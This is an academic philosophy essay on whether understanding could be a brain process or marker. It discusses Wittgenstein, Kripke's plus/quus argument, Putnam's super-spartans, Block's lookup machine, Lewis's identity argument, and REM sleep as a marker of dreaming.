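Philosophers disagree about how much the questions show. Mole (2018), in *Wittgenstein on the duration and timing of mental phenomena*, finds at least six reasons why such questions can be awkward, some of which reveal little about understanding in particular. One reason is vagueness. Another is that whether something happened at a given time may depend on later events. For example, nobody can start a stopwatch at the winning goal of a football match, because nobody knows that it is the winning goal until the match has ended. Mole also holds that understanding has a duration. In his example, Smith understood the scoring of one-day cricket from the time she studied the rules until the authorities changed them.

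Abilities raise a separate difficulty, which Mole finds in a remark in *Zettel*. Suppose a calculation takes a minute and a half, and at noon a man will become too weak to calculate. If he had started at two minutes to twelve, he would be in the middle of it at one minute to twelve and finish in time. If he starts at one minute to twelve, he will never finish. So at one minute to twelve he could have been doing the calculation, but it is too late for him to do it. Mole thinks dispositions in general have this feature, since a smith who can forge a rod only while it is hot enough has the same problem.

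Mole thinks the awkwardness has a different main reason. In chess, it would be odd to ask how long someone was moving a bishop. The move takes a few seconds, but the rules deal only with where the bishop was and where it is now. In his view, understanding is likewise a process by which people come to know what a rule requires, but not a process within the "game" in which people judge thoughts correct or incorrect. He therefore rejects the common reading of §154, on which Wittgenstein, in saying that understanding is not a mental process, classifies it as a disposition instead.

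Mole's reading fits the case of someone working out a rule, which is a process that takes time. It fits the notes to §149 less well, since they concern a word that someone has understood since yesterday and a game that someone has known for years. In those notes, Wittgenstein contrasts understanding with depression, excitement and pain, which are all states of consciousness. The contrast gives good reason to say that understanding is not a state of consciousness, but it does not rule out a brain structure, which could also last all night without being conscious. Someone who identifies understanding with something in the brain can therefore give up the claim that it is a brain process and say that it is a lasting brain structure.

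### The ability and its vehicle

Wittgenstein considers a similar proposal in §149. He says that someone who calls knowing the alphabet a state of mind is thinking of a state of an apparatus, perhaps the brain, by which we explain how a person shows that knowledge. He objects that there should be two separate criteria for such a state, one for what the apparatus does and one for how it is constructed.

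A locksmith has two independent ways to find out whether a key opens a door. He can try it, or he can measure the key and the lock. When people say that B can recite the alphabet because he is in the state of knowing it, they usually have only the first kind of evidence. They infer the state from the fact that he can recite the alphabet, so their explanation adds nothing to what they already knew. Neuroscientists may be able to do better, since they can examine a structure in B's brain without hearing him recite anything, but they should then say what the structure is.

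In *The Metaphysics of Mind* (1989), the philosopher Anthony Kenny distinguishes an ability from its exercise and from its vehicle, the physical ingredient or structure that gives something the ability. Whisky has the power to make people drunk even while the bottle is sealed, and the vehicle of that power is the alcohol. A chemist can weigh the alcohol but not the power. Similarly, a structure in B's brain may be the vehicle of his ability to continue the series. The structure has a size and a location, a scanner may detect it, and a stroke may destroy it.

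An ability can also change while its vehicle stays the same. A key can open a front door because of its shape, but if someone changes the lock, the key no longer opens the door, even though its shape is the same. Wittgenstein makes similar points about machines. In §194 he distinguishes the possibility of a movement from the physical conditions for it, such as the play between a socket and a pin. In §6 he says that a brake-lever is a brake-lever only together with the rest of the mechanism, and that separated from its support it "may be anything, or nothing".

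A defender of identity may reply that whisky's power to make people drunk is identical to the alcohol in it. Kenny's distinction does not refute him, because he will say that "alcohol" and "what makes whisky intoxicating" are two descriptions of one ingredient. But whisky also contains water and many other substances, and nobody could have found out which one was the vehicle without observing what happened to drinkers. Likewise, researchers looking for the vehicle of B's understanding need to know what B can do.

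The distinction also explains why a brain scan might be useful. Mole quotes a remark from *Zettel* that one can spot-check whether a state of consciousness is still going on, but not whether a disposition is. One can, however, check for a vehicle at any time, as a chemist can check whether the alcohol is still in the bottle. If researchers had already established which structure enables people to continue the series, they could check whether B still has it while he is asleep.

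### Plus and quus

But could the structure show which rule B has understood? In §185 a pupil has learned to write series when given orders such as "+1" and "+2", and the teacher has tested him on numbers up to 1000. Asked to continue the "+2" series beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil says that he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil may naturally take the order to mean adding 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000, and so on.

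The philosopher Saul Kripke developed this example into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic says she should have answered 5 if she still means what she used to mean by "plus". Perhaps, the sceptic suggests, she never meant addition but "quus", where x quus y is x + y if both numbers are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both rules. The sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition.

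She may say that she had instructions in mind, such as to count out 68 marbles, then 57 more, and then count the whole heap. The sceptic then asks how she knows that by "count" she didn't mean something that matches counting only when the heap is small. The same question arises about any other instructions.

A more promising answer is that she was disposed all along to say 125. Kripke has three objections to this. Her dispositions are finite, since she would die before she finished reading some numbers, whereas addition gives an answer for every pair of numbers. She may also be disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry the 1, she will answer 115, and if her dispositions determined what she meant, 115 would be correct by her rule and she would have made no mistake. Finally, a disposition determines only what she *will* say, but what she meant by "plus" was supposed to determine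 what she *should* say.

One could try to remove the first two problems by asking what she would say if she had unlimited memory and never made slips. Kripke replies that nobody knows what someone with so much extra brain would do, and that she might go mad. Stipulating that she never makes slips also assumes which answers are correct.

Looking inside her head does not help, because any mechanism there is finite too and can go wrong. Wittgenstein notes in §193 that people who use a drawing of a machine to show how it moves often forget that the real parts may bend, break or melt. If a mechanism in her brain produces 115, an engineer can call this a malfunction only if he already knows that the mechanism is supposed to add. Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about her, inside or out, settles that she meant plus. On what Kripke calls the sceptical solution, other people are entitled to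 say that she means plus as long as her answers agree well enough with theirs.

Schroeder replies to an argument of this kind, though his reply concerns rules in general and not "quus". The argument is that because people can interpret a rule in various ways, the rule cannot determine how to go on. Schroeder compares this to arguing that because someone could always steal your bicycle, you can never use it. He accepts that if every rule needed an interpretation, every interpretation would need another, and nobody could follow any rule. But the woman does not choose between interpretations when she sees "68 + 57". Her training taught her to react to such signs in a certain way, and she now reacts that way.

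The sceptic is right that the sums she practised fit quus as well as plus, but he ignores how her teachers explained and corrected them. A teacher who wanted her to give 5 for every sum with a number of 57 or more would have had to mention the exception, just as someone who teaches chess has to mention castling. If the sceptic then asks how she knows that her teachers' words had no hidden exceptions, he is again assuming that words need an interpretation before anyone can follow them. Schroeder's reply seems right about how people follow rules. It does not supply the kind of fact the sceptic demanded, but it gives a reason to think nobody needs one.

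Kripke and Schroeder disagree about whether there is a paradox, but neither thinks that a pattern in someone's head could by itself establish that she is adding. To call the pattern a marker of understanding *addition*, researchers have to rely on a practice in which 125 is the right answer to 68 + 57.

### Understanding that never shows

If understanding is an ability, a person may have it and never use it. Putnam imagined an extreme version of this for pain in *Brains and Behaviour*, a paper he presented in 1961. It describes a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain as much as anyone but have trained themselves not to wince, scream or sweat. They admit that they are in agony, but in pleasant, well-modulated voices. Putnam then adds "super-super-spartans", who are born with an adult command of language and a full set of spartan beliefs, and who pretend not to know what pain is.

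Putnam was attacking logical behaviourism, which originally held that all talk about the mind can be translated into talk about actual or possible behaviour. He compared pain to a disease. Polio is what normally causes certain symptoms, but a patient may have polio without them, because a cause is not made up of its effects. He concluded that no statement about behaviour follows from the statement that someone is in pain, not even one hedged with "normally" or "probably".

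His conclusion is less damaging to the criteria of understanding than it seems. Imagine a community of spartan mathematicians who think it disgraceful to continue a series in front of anyone. They still have the ability, since they would write 41 after 29 if they changed their minds. A behaviourist about pain cannot give this answer, because pain is not an ability. The example does show that someone may understand without ever satisfying the criteria, which matters a good deal for patients whom an injury has left unable to respond. This is consistent with the criteria being grounds for saying that someone understands, because failing to satisfy them need not be a ground for denying it.

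Putnam also distinguishes between what has to be true for people to talk about pain as they do and what has to be true for pain to exist. He is willing to explain the word "pain" as the feeling that people normally express by wincing or saying "ouch", but he objects to inferring that there could be no pain in a world where nobody did either. A Wittgensteinian can accept that objection, since criteria are part of how the word is explained.

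Putnam thinks that scientists could find out what the super-super-spartans feel. He supposes that pain in ordinary people always goes with a certain "spike" in the brain's electrical activity. He grants that this correlation, however carefully checked, would not establish that the super-super-spartans are in pain, because the spartans' brains may work differently. He then supposes that brains give off "V-waves", which a simple scheme decodes into coherent English. In ordinary people, the decoded sentences match what they are thinking. If the same scheme turns the spartans' waves into sentences about unbearable pain, chance is not a serious explanation, and a good theory of the brain may rule out the other explanations besides pain.

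V-waves would be a very good marker, but only because the scientists had tested their decoding scheme on ordinary people, whose thoughts they could find out in other ways. Putnam also admits that further evidence could overturn the result. He imagines a second kind of wave, found only in the spartans, that decodes into sentences mocking the scientists for having trusted V-waves.

### The machine that looks up every answer

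The opposite case is a machine that behaves exactly as if it understood. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. By "intelligence" Block means the possession of thought or reason, not cleverness. He notes that two people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. A large, well-funded team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by choosing the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

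The machine stores this list. When someone types a sentence, it finds all the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the second sentence in it. When the person replies, it finds all the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this for an hour, and its replies are always sensible because the programmers made sure of that in advance. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster".

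Nobody could build such a machine in practice. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. At a hundred sentences an hour, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his opponents are saying what intelligence *is*, so a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute them. He also argues that the machine need not be limited to typing. People's senses can distinguish only finitely many things in a given time, so the programmers could list fitting responses to everything a robot might see or hear.

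*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. This would help a defender of outward criteria, but only if the behaviour has a defect that Block has not ruled out. One possible defect is that the machine's replies leave out recent news, because the programmers wrote them long ago. Block answers that an intelligent person who had spent twenty-five years on a desert island would not know the news either.

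If Block is right, a certain kind of internal organisation may seem to be one of the criteria of intelligence, and presumably of understanding too. He considers the objection that this would give the word "intelligence" a new meaning, and answers with an example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, then copies the second's reply against the first, and so on. Both games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that Jones is any good at chess. Block concludes that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows good performances to be misleading.

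A Wittgensteinian can agree, because criteria are defeasible, and people can find Jones out without looking in his head, by learning where his moves come from. In §142 Wittgenstein says that weighing cheese to fix its price would lose its point if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. Likewise, sensible conversation is a good ground for saying that someone understands because people normally learn a language and then reply for themselves, without answers written out beforehand. Someone who opened Block's machine and found the list would learn that these normal circumstances do not hold and would withdraw her judgement, as a teacher does on finding that a pupil had the answers hidden.

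On this view, facts about internal organisation can show that something lacks understanding even though it meets the criteria, but they are not criteria themselves. Block's position is similar. He says that if Martians who talked, traded and made films like us turned out to think by quite different mechanisms, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. His argument requires only that some kinds of mechanism rule out intelligence, and he admits that he cannot say much about what kind intelligence needs.

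Block adds that it is logically possible for the list to come into existence by accident, without any programmers. Then nobody wrote the replies beforehand, and the machine is not repeating anyone else's thoughts. A Wittgensteinian can compare it to the pupil in §157 who happens to make the right sound when he sees his first written word. The teacher calls that an accident, and an hour of sensible replies from an accidental list would be a far greater one. I think this is the right response, but it depends on how the machine produces its replies and not just on what they are.

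Ordinary cases of looking up answers are easier to judge because the list runs out. A student who has memorised the first fifty numbers in B's series will do as well as B until the teacher asks for the fifty-first, which is 2,651. A researcher who could see that the student, or a language model adding two numbers, was only recalling a list would have good reason to expect failure on questions the list didn't cover.

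## Could understanding be discovered to be a brain process?

People talked about lightning and water long before scientists discovered that lightning is an electrical discharge and that water is H2O. These are theoretical identifications, scientific claims that two descriptions refer to the same thing. Perhaps neuroscientists could similarly discover that B's understanding of the series 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 is N, the brain process that occurs in everyone who can continue the series.

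### The table and the packing case

Place defended identifications of this kind by distinguishing two uses of the word "is". "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition, but we can find out whether "His table is an old packing case" is true only by looking at the table. The meaning of "table" implies nothing about packing cases, but one object can be both.

People normally assume that two expressions with unconnected meanings refer to different things. Place thought this assumption was usually right, and used clouds to explain why it sometimes fails. From the ground, a cloud looks like a large fleecy mass. Anyone close enough to see the droplets is inside it, and calls it fog or mist. Nobody can make both observations at once, so the meanings of "cloud" and "mass of droplets" remain unconnected, even though both expressions refer to the same thing. The same might be true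 of understanding and N, since for most of history no teacher could watch a pupil's brain while marking his answers.

Place himself didn't extend his proposal to understanding. He followed Wittgenstein and the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle in analysing it in terms of dispositions to behave. One of his examples of an "is" of *definition* is the statement that to understand an instruction is to be able to act on it appropriately.

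Smart explained how people could talk about a brain process without knowing that they were doing so. He imagined a nation of late risers who talk about the Evening Star but have never seen the Morning Star. Both are the planet Venus, so they are talking about the Morning Star without knowing it. In Smart's view, a man who reports an orange after-image is saying roughly that something is going on in him like what goes on when he sees an orange. The man leaves open what that something is, just as a person who says "Someone is in the room" may be talking about a doctor without ever having heard of doctors.

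"Now I understand" could work in the same way. B would be saying that something has happened in him like what happened on other occasions when he could go on. What happened might be N. But Smart claimed only that a sensation statement, *in so far as* it is a report, reports a brain process. If B's words are a signal, like the man's "Got it!" on the stairs, they may not report anything, in which case Smart's account would not apply to them.

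### Fixing what a word refers to

Place and Smart thought these identities were contingent, meaning they could have been false. As *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015) explains, Kripke argued that they were wrong, both about lightning and water and about the mind. If water is H2O, then nothing could have been water without being H2O, even though chemists had to do experiments to discover that water is H2O.

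It is more useful here to distinguish, as Kripke (1980) does in *Naming and Necessity*, between giving the meaning of a word and fixing what it refers to. Someone can fix the length called "one metre" by pointing to a particular stick. But "one metre" does not then *mean* "the length of this stick", because the stick might have been longer if someone had heated it, and a metre would not have been. Similarly, people can use a certain sensation to pick out heat, but fires would still have been hot if humans had lacked that sensation.

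The criteria of understanding might play the same role, as Koethe proposed for mental words in general. If so, the fact that we judge understanding by what people do does not show that understanding consists in what they do. But this proposal assumes that "understanding" refers to an inner state, and anyone who thinks it refers to an ability will want a reason for that assumption.

Kripke did not think pain could be identified with a brain state as easily as heat can be identified with molecular motion. Heat can exist where nobody feels it, whereas anything that feels like pain is pain. Understanding is more like heat in this respect, because B can have every feeling of understanding the series and still continue it wrongly by writing 39. So Kripke's objection about pain doesn't rule out identifying understanding with something in the brain.

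### Lewis's argument

Smart preferred identity because it was simpler. The American philosopher David Lewis wanted a stronger reason. He argued in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (Lewis, 1966) that anyone who accepts two premises has to accept the identity, however untidy or uneconomical it may be. That paper concerns experiences, but Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, applied the argument to mental states in general. For understanding it would go as follows:

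1. Understanding a series is the state that plays a certain causal role. Teaching and examples typically produce it, and it typically leads people to continue the series correctly, explain it and notice mistakes.
2. In human beings, the state that plays this role is a certain state of the brain.
3. Therefore, in human beings, understanding a series is that state of the brain.

The first premise is supposed to come from the meaning of "understanding" and the second from neuroscience. Lewis compared this with finding out how a bicycle lock works. Everyone knows that setting the combination unlocks it, and that an unlocked lock opens when pulled gently. Someone who takes the lock apart finds a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open when pulled. So, for locks of this kind, being unlocked *is* having the slots lined up.

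Lewis used a detective story to explain how an ordinary word could get its meaning from a causal role. In a country house, a detective describes how X, Y and Z murdered Mr Body. The listeners have never heard these names before, so they know only what the detective says about X, for instance that X fired three shots through the French windows. If they learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

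Lewis put this in a formula. Let T[x] be the story with the variables x in place of the new names t. The names then have the definition

t = the one x such that T[x].

If investigators find that r is the only x such that T[x], it follows that t = r, so they do not have to assume the identity for the sake of simplicity.

For mental words, the "story" is the collection of platitudes about the mind that everybody knows and knows that everybody else knows. Lewis included platitudes about what mental states do in combination, and required only that most of the platitudes be true. He admitted that it is a myth that mental words were introduced in this way, but thought that they mean what they would mean if the myth were true.

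The Australian philosopher David Armstrong held a similar view. According to *Materialism, Then and Now* (2020), he summed it up, "sacrificing all accuracy for brevity", by saying that the mind is not behaviour but the cause of behaviour. He thought that once people grant this, identifying mental states with brain states is nearly as good a bet as identifying the gene with DNA. The critical article *A Materialist Fallacy of Mind* (1970) opens with that comparison.

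Wittgenstein's question was why N should be the understanding, and on this argument the reason is that N does what understanding does. The argument also explains why correlation was not enough. Lewis pointed out that a "power on" light may correlate perfectly with the current in a motor, although only the current makes the motor go. Likewise, M occurred in all 40 people who could continue the series, but if it contributes nothing to their getting 41, it does not play the role of understanding.

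But researchers still need independent criteria of understanding to use this argument. The first premise lists what people already count as grounds for saying that someone understands. The second requires researchers to find the state that leads people to continue the series *correctly*, and they cannot learn from N that 41 is correct and 39 is not. Lewis offered his view partly to explain why so many philosophers had found talk of criteria plausible.

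He did think criteria were inadequate by themselves. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory* he described a perfect actor who pretends for the rest of his life to have an experience, and a total paralytic who can never show the experience she has. Someone judging by behaviour alone would wrongly conclude that the actor has the experience and could not tell whether the paralytic does. But if the experience is a state with typical causes and effects, it can occur without its usual effects or be absent when they are present. Once researchers know which state has those causes and effects in typical cases, they have a reason to look for it in a woman who cannot move.

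### Is there a single state that plays the role?

The first premise assumes that one state underlies everything people do when they understand something. This assumption is safe for a lock, since an unlocked lock does only one thing. But B writes 41, says that the next gap is 12, objects when the teacher writes 40, and recognises the series when someone reads it out. These responses may have several causes, since a stroke might leave him able to continue the series but unable to explain it, or the reverse.

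Lewis thinks that if two different trios fitted the detective's story equally well, we should probably say that the story is false and that X, Y and Z name nobody. By the same reasoning, if several brain states had equally good claims to the role of understanding, "understanding" would name nothing. But B plainly understands the series, so it would be more reasonable to conclude that the word was never the name of a single state with this role. Lewis can fairly reply that a complicated network of states might jointly play the role, but researchers would have to find such a network before they could say what understanding is.

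Whatever plays the role must also last as long as B's understanding does. Lewis suggested treating supposed dispositions as states with causal roles, and quoted the philosopher W. V. Quine's description of them as "built-in, enduring structural traits". A lasting connection in the brain is therefore a much better candidate than N.

Owens (2014), in a doctoral thesis, rejects this treatment of dispositions. He argues that ascribing a disposition to something does not pick out an internal state with a causal role, but can still give a causal explanation. For example, a man who says that a vase broke because it was fragile has explained something even if he knows nothing about the structure of glass. A follower of Lewis would answer that the man has referred to that structure without being able to describe it. Both sides can account for what the man says, so the example does not settle the matter.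 They disagree about what kind of thing a word like "fragile" refers to, and the same disagreement arises about "understands".

### Different brains, same understanding

Lewis claimed only that, for these locks, being unlocked is having the slots lined up. A padlock that opens with a key has no slotted discs, but it can also be unlocked. If mental states are like this, creatures with different brains could be in the same mental state. Philosophers call this multiple realisation.

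The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* describes how Fodor and Putnam used this point against identifying kinds of mental state with kinds of brain state. Suppose anything counts as understanding if it meets a causal condition C. Then any number of different physical properties, such as P1 and P2, might meet C in different creatures. Understanding could not be identical with P1, because a creature with P2 would understand without having P1. Fodor added that the physical states grouped together by a psychological term might have no interesting physical properties in common.

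This could happen even with B's series. One person finds the formula n² + n − 1, and another looks at the gaps between the numbers. Both write 41, 55, 71 and can explain what they are doing. Researchers might find one brain structure in everyone who uses the formula and a different one in everyone who uses the gaps, but nobody would conclude that only the first group understands the series. It was generous to assume that all 40 people in the invented experiment shared N.

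Kripke notes that identity theorists have wanted to make several kinds of identification. One identifies a kind of mental state with a kind of brain state, such as pain with the firing of C-fibres. Another identifies a particular mental state with a particular brain state, such as Jones's pain at six o'clock with what was happening in Jones's C-fibres at that time. Of these two, multiple realisation is an objection only to the first. B's understanding could still be a state of B's brain, even if A's understanding is a quite different state of A's brain.

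Lewis accepted that his identities might hold only for one species, or even for one person. But this makes a brain marker less useful. If N is understanding only in people who found the formula, its absence in someone who did not find it is no evidence that she does not understand.

Lewis himself raised a further complication in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, where he distinguished an experience from the attribute of having it. The experience is whatever state plays the role, while the attribute is being in *some* state that plays the role. The person who found the formula and the person who looked at the gaps share the attribute, though they may not share a brain state. That attribute is very close to what Kenny would call an ability, and the brain state to what he would call its vehicle. When a teacher says that both pupils understand the series, she seems to be talking about the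 attribute they share.

### Understanding as part of a theory

Lewis agreed with Wittgenstein that the meaning of "understanding" connects it with correct answers. Anyone who denies this seems forced to say that people discovered the connection by observation, as they discovered that a red patch goes with toothache. In *Operationalism and ordinary language* (1965), Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor proposed a third option. They argued that Wittgenstein's philosophy of mind rested on an "operationalistic" view of language, which ties the meaning of a word too closely to the tests people use to apply it.

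Chihara and Fodor proposed instead that people explain what others do using a theory about beliefs, memories, intentions and so on, and that correct answers are evidence of understanding because this theory connects the two. Physicists similarly take a trail of droplets in a cloud chamber as evidence of a charged particle. They accept this link because it belongs to a theory that explains the trails and much else, not because "charged particle" means "thing that leaves a trail" or because anyone established the link by watching the particles and the trails separately. Chihara and Fodor thought that psychologists could justify new evidence about the mind in a similar way, including eye movements as evidence of dreaming.

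In *Psychological Concepts, Explication, and Ordinary Language*, Putnam (1957) had described how such a theory might grow. In his example, doctors are fairly sure that a virus causes polio but do not know which one. They begin with a list of symptoms, add a new indicator if it helps predict the symptoms already on the list, and drop an indicator if it agrees less and less with the others. If the indicators fall into two groups, the doctors may conclude that there are two diseases. Eventually they identify the virus, and a patient who had all the symptoms without the virus turns out not to have had polio.

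Putnam thought that the word "anger" could develop in the same way, and so perhaps could "understanding". He pointed out that when scientists drop a bad indicator of a disease, they say they were mistaken about it, not that the patient has the disease by definition. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that a particular test of understanding, such as continuing a series, could never be rejected.

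A theory that understanding is a brain process has to begin with data about understanding. Doctors found the polio virus because they started with a group of people, all or most of whom had polio. If they had started with people who had broken their legs, they would not have found it. Trigg and Kalish (2011), in *Explaining How the Mind Works*, likewise argue that cognitive scientists could not say what their science was about unless they could already use words such as "belief" and "thought" competently.

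A defender of the third option can accept this, since he never claimed that theories start from nothing. He can add that scientists may later correct any item in the original data by relying on the rest. That seems right, so criteria can be revised, but scientists still could not have used N to validate N. A theory would not be a theory of understanding if it predicted N perfectly but had nothing to do with who can continue a series, follow an order or explain a word.

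One of Putnam's claims seems to threaten the view that "understanding" does not mean a brain process. He wrote that "anger", at least in physical science, means a state of the cortex that nobody can yet define. Yet he had just said that philosophers were right that "the sensation blue" cannot *mean* a physical state, and wrong only to infer that it cannot *be* one. The two statements are most simply reconciled if the first is about what a word refers to and the second is about what speakers must know to use it. In the second sense, B's teacher knows what "understanding" means without knowing anything about the cortex.

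### Can experiments choose identity?

If the theory is in place and the correlation is perfect, could further evidence show that the brain state *is* the mental state? Kriegel raises this question about consciousness in *Beyond the Neural Correlates of Consciousness* and lists six explanations of a correlation. Three are causal, like the rivals to identity in the case of N. On the other three, the brain state constitutes the conscious state, the brain state consists of the conscious state, or both consist of the same third thing. Kriegel suggests that the two leading explanations, that the brain state causes consciousness and that it constitutes it, may fit the results of every possible experiment equally well, though he says he is not entirely persuaded.

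Although a cause normally comes before its effect, timing doesn't settle whether a brain state causes a conscious state or constitutes it. Suppose one brain state always follows another, and a conscious state occurs at the same time as the second. The second brain state could constitute the conscious state, or the first could cause it. Researchers also have to rely on the person's introspection to time the conscious state, and introspection takes time and is itself conscious. They could correct for the delay only if they already knew whether the brain state behind the introspection caused it or constituted it.

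Another test is to look for intermediate steps. Chemical reactions come between striking a match and the flame, but nothing comes between H2O and water. But a dualist such as Chalmers, who thinks consciousness is as basic as the fundamental properties in physics, would not expect to find steps between it and its physical causes either.

Smart had also said that no conceivable experiment could decide between his view and the view that experiences are non-physical by-products of the brain. He compared the second view to the theory of Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who held that God created the earth about 6,000 years ago with the fossils already in the rocks. No evidence could refute Gosse, but his theory leaves millions of facts unexplained, and Smart thought simplicity was a good enough reason to reject it.

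Kriegel doubts that simplicity is a good reason to accept the identity theory. Biologists may reasonably prefer an explanation that involves one event to an explanation that involves two of the same kind. If two independent events have probabilities of 70 and 50 per cent, the probability that both happened is only 35 per cent. But the identity theorist proposes fewer *kinds* of thing, and Kriegel does not see why a world with fewer kinds should be more probable.

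His doubts count for less against identifying understanding with something in the brain than against identifying consciousness with it. If two people can continue the series, explain it and correct mistakes in it equally well, and neither is relying on someone else's answers, it is hard to imagine a further fact that would mean only one of them understands. Many philosophers think they can imagine such a fact about consciousness. And if Lewis is right that understanding is whatever plays a certain role, the identity follows from his premises without appealing to simplicity. That leaves the question of whether his first premise is true, which a faster scanner or a larger sample would not settle.

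### Do brains understand?

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued that neuroscientists often wrongly say that the brain sees, decides or believes something, when only a person or an animal can do so. They called this the "mereological fallacy", after mereology, the theory of parts and wholes. Trigg and Kalish quote their remark that one could not think without very specific neural activities, "but it is I who think, not my brain."

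Their reason comes from Wittgenstein, who said that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can see or be conscious. B can write 41 and tell his teacher about the gaps. His brain makes this possible, but it does not write or talk, so nobody could apply the usual criteria of understanding to it.

The philosopher John Searle replied that Bennett and Hacker had confused the grounds for using a word with the facts that the word describes. We judge from a man's behaviour that he is in pain, he argued, but the pain is not the behaviour, and it may well be in his brain. Humphries, who discusses the exchange in *Do Brains Think?*, points out that Bennett and Hacker never equated pain with behaviour. They accept that an animal can be in pain without showing it. Searle is right, though, that the criteria alone do not settle where understanding is or what it consists of.

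Searle also said that denying that thinking occurs in the brain is like denying that digestion occurs in the stomach. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because a surgeon can open a stomach and see how far a meal has been digested without asking the patient anything. To tell from the brain whether the patient understands algebra, the surgeon must already know a good deal about what people with such brains can do.

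The philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned Bennett and Hacker's sharp distinction between conceptual questions, which they reserved for philosophers, and factual ones. Humphries reports one objection, that answers to conceptual questions also seem to be true or false. Dennett agreed that it is a mistake to credit parts of the brain with beliefs or pains in the full sense, but thought it useful to credit them with something like a simplified form of belief. An engineer can harmlessly say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold if this helps him predict what it will do, but he would be wrong to offer that description as evidence that the thermostat understands temperature.

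Bennett and Hacker may well be right that people, not brains, understand things, but this does not refute Lewis. A lock's being unlocked may consist in its slots being lined up, yet the lock is unlocked, not the slots. Similarly, B's understanding could be a state of his brain even though B, not his brain, understands. Trigg and Kalish go further and say that brain events only enable people to think, on the grounds that competent speakers already know what thinking is. But competent speakers also knew what water was, in that they could recognise it and talk about it, and they still had something to learn from chemists.

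### Which of the three claims survives?

Even if scientists could discover that understanding is a brain process, a neural marker of it would still have to be validated by something other than itself. Lewis needs ordinary judgements about understanding to specify the causal role, and Putnam needs them to start his list of symptoms. The discovery also would not show that the word "understanding" means a brain process. Lewis himself says that descriptions of experiences and descriptions of brain states differ in sense even when they refer to the same thing.

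The claim that understanding is not a process is harder to assess. B's understanding lasts too long to be N or any other brief event, but it could still be a lasting structure in his brain. Ruling that out requires showing that "understanding" refers to what B can do and not to whatever enables him to do it. Ordinary use of the word favours this view, especially when people with different brain structures understand the same thing, but does not prove it.

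## Can a marker correct the criterion it was tested against?

N and R are imaginary, but sleep researchers found a real marker in the 1950s, and some came to trust it more than the reports they had used to test it. Eugene Aserinsky, a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, noticed that sleepers' eyes move rapidly at certain times of the night. He and his supervisor, Nathaniel Kleitman, guessed that the sleepers were looking at the images in their dreams. According to *Dreaming and REM sleep, history and current conceptions* (Montangero, 2018), they woke ten people at various times. The sleepers described detailed dreams after 75 per cent of awakenings from this rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, but after only 9 per cent of awakenings when their eyes were still.

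In 1957 Kleitman and another of his students, William Dement, published a larger study. They attached electrodes beside the eyes and on the scalps of nine adults, woke them with a doorbell, and asked them to describe any dream to a recording device near the bed. The sleepers did not know which kind of sleep they had been in. Simply Psychology's *Dement and Kleitman (1957)* gives the counts:

| Kind of sleep | Awakenings | Dream reported | No dream reported |
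|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 191 | 152 (80%) | 39 |
| Non-REM | 160 | 11 (7%) | 149 |

Dement and Kleitman also woke people five or fifteen minutes into a REM period and asked whether they had been dreaming for five minutes or fifteen. People chose correctly on 45 of 51 occasions after five minutes and 47 of 60 after fifteen. Dement and Kleitman concluded that recording eye movements was an objective method for studying dreams.

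The table does not show that people dream when and only when they are in REM sleep. Montangero points out that the Chicago researchers interpreted silence differently depending on the sleep stage. When someone woke with nothing to tell, they concluded that he had not been dreaming if he woke from non-REM sleep, but that he had forgotten his dream if he woke from REM sleep. So they were already using the marker to decide which reports to believe. If they had taken silence to mean "no dream" in both cases, they would have had 39 examples of REM sleep without dreaming. If they had taken it to mean "forgotten" in both cases, any of the other 149 awakenings might have interrupted a dream.

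Dement went further and titled a 1960 paper on depriving people of REM sleep "The effect of dream deprivation". Infants spend about fifteen hours a day in a kind of sleep that resembles REM, so some professors even told their students that infants dream for that long, although no infant had ever reported a dream.

### Malcolm's objection and Putnam's reply

Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher who had studied with Wittgenstein, thought this way of talking was confused. In his book *Dreaming* (1959), he argued that people learn what a dream is from the practice of telling dreams, and that the criterion for whether someone has dreamed is what they say when they wake up. In a chapter also called *Dreaming*, Sutton explains that Malcolm thought nobody could establish a physiological criterion without relying on those reports.

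Malcolm concluded that scientists who used REM sleep as the criterion of dreaming would be making "radical conceptual changes", not measuring dreams more precisely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)*, he pointed out that someone would then have to tell people who had just woken up whether they had dreamed. He granted that scientists might find it natural to adopt REM as a convention.

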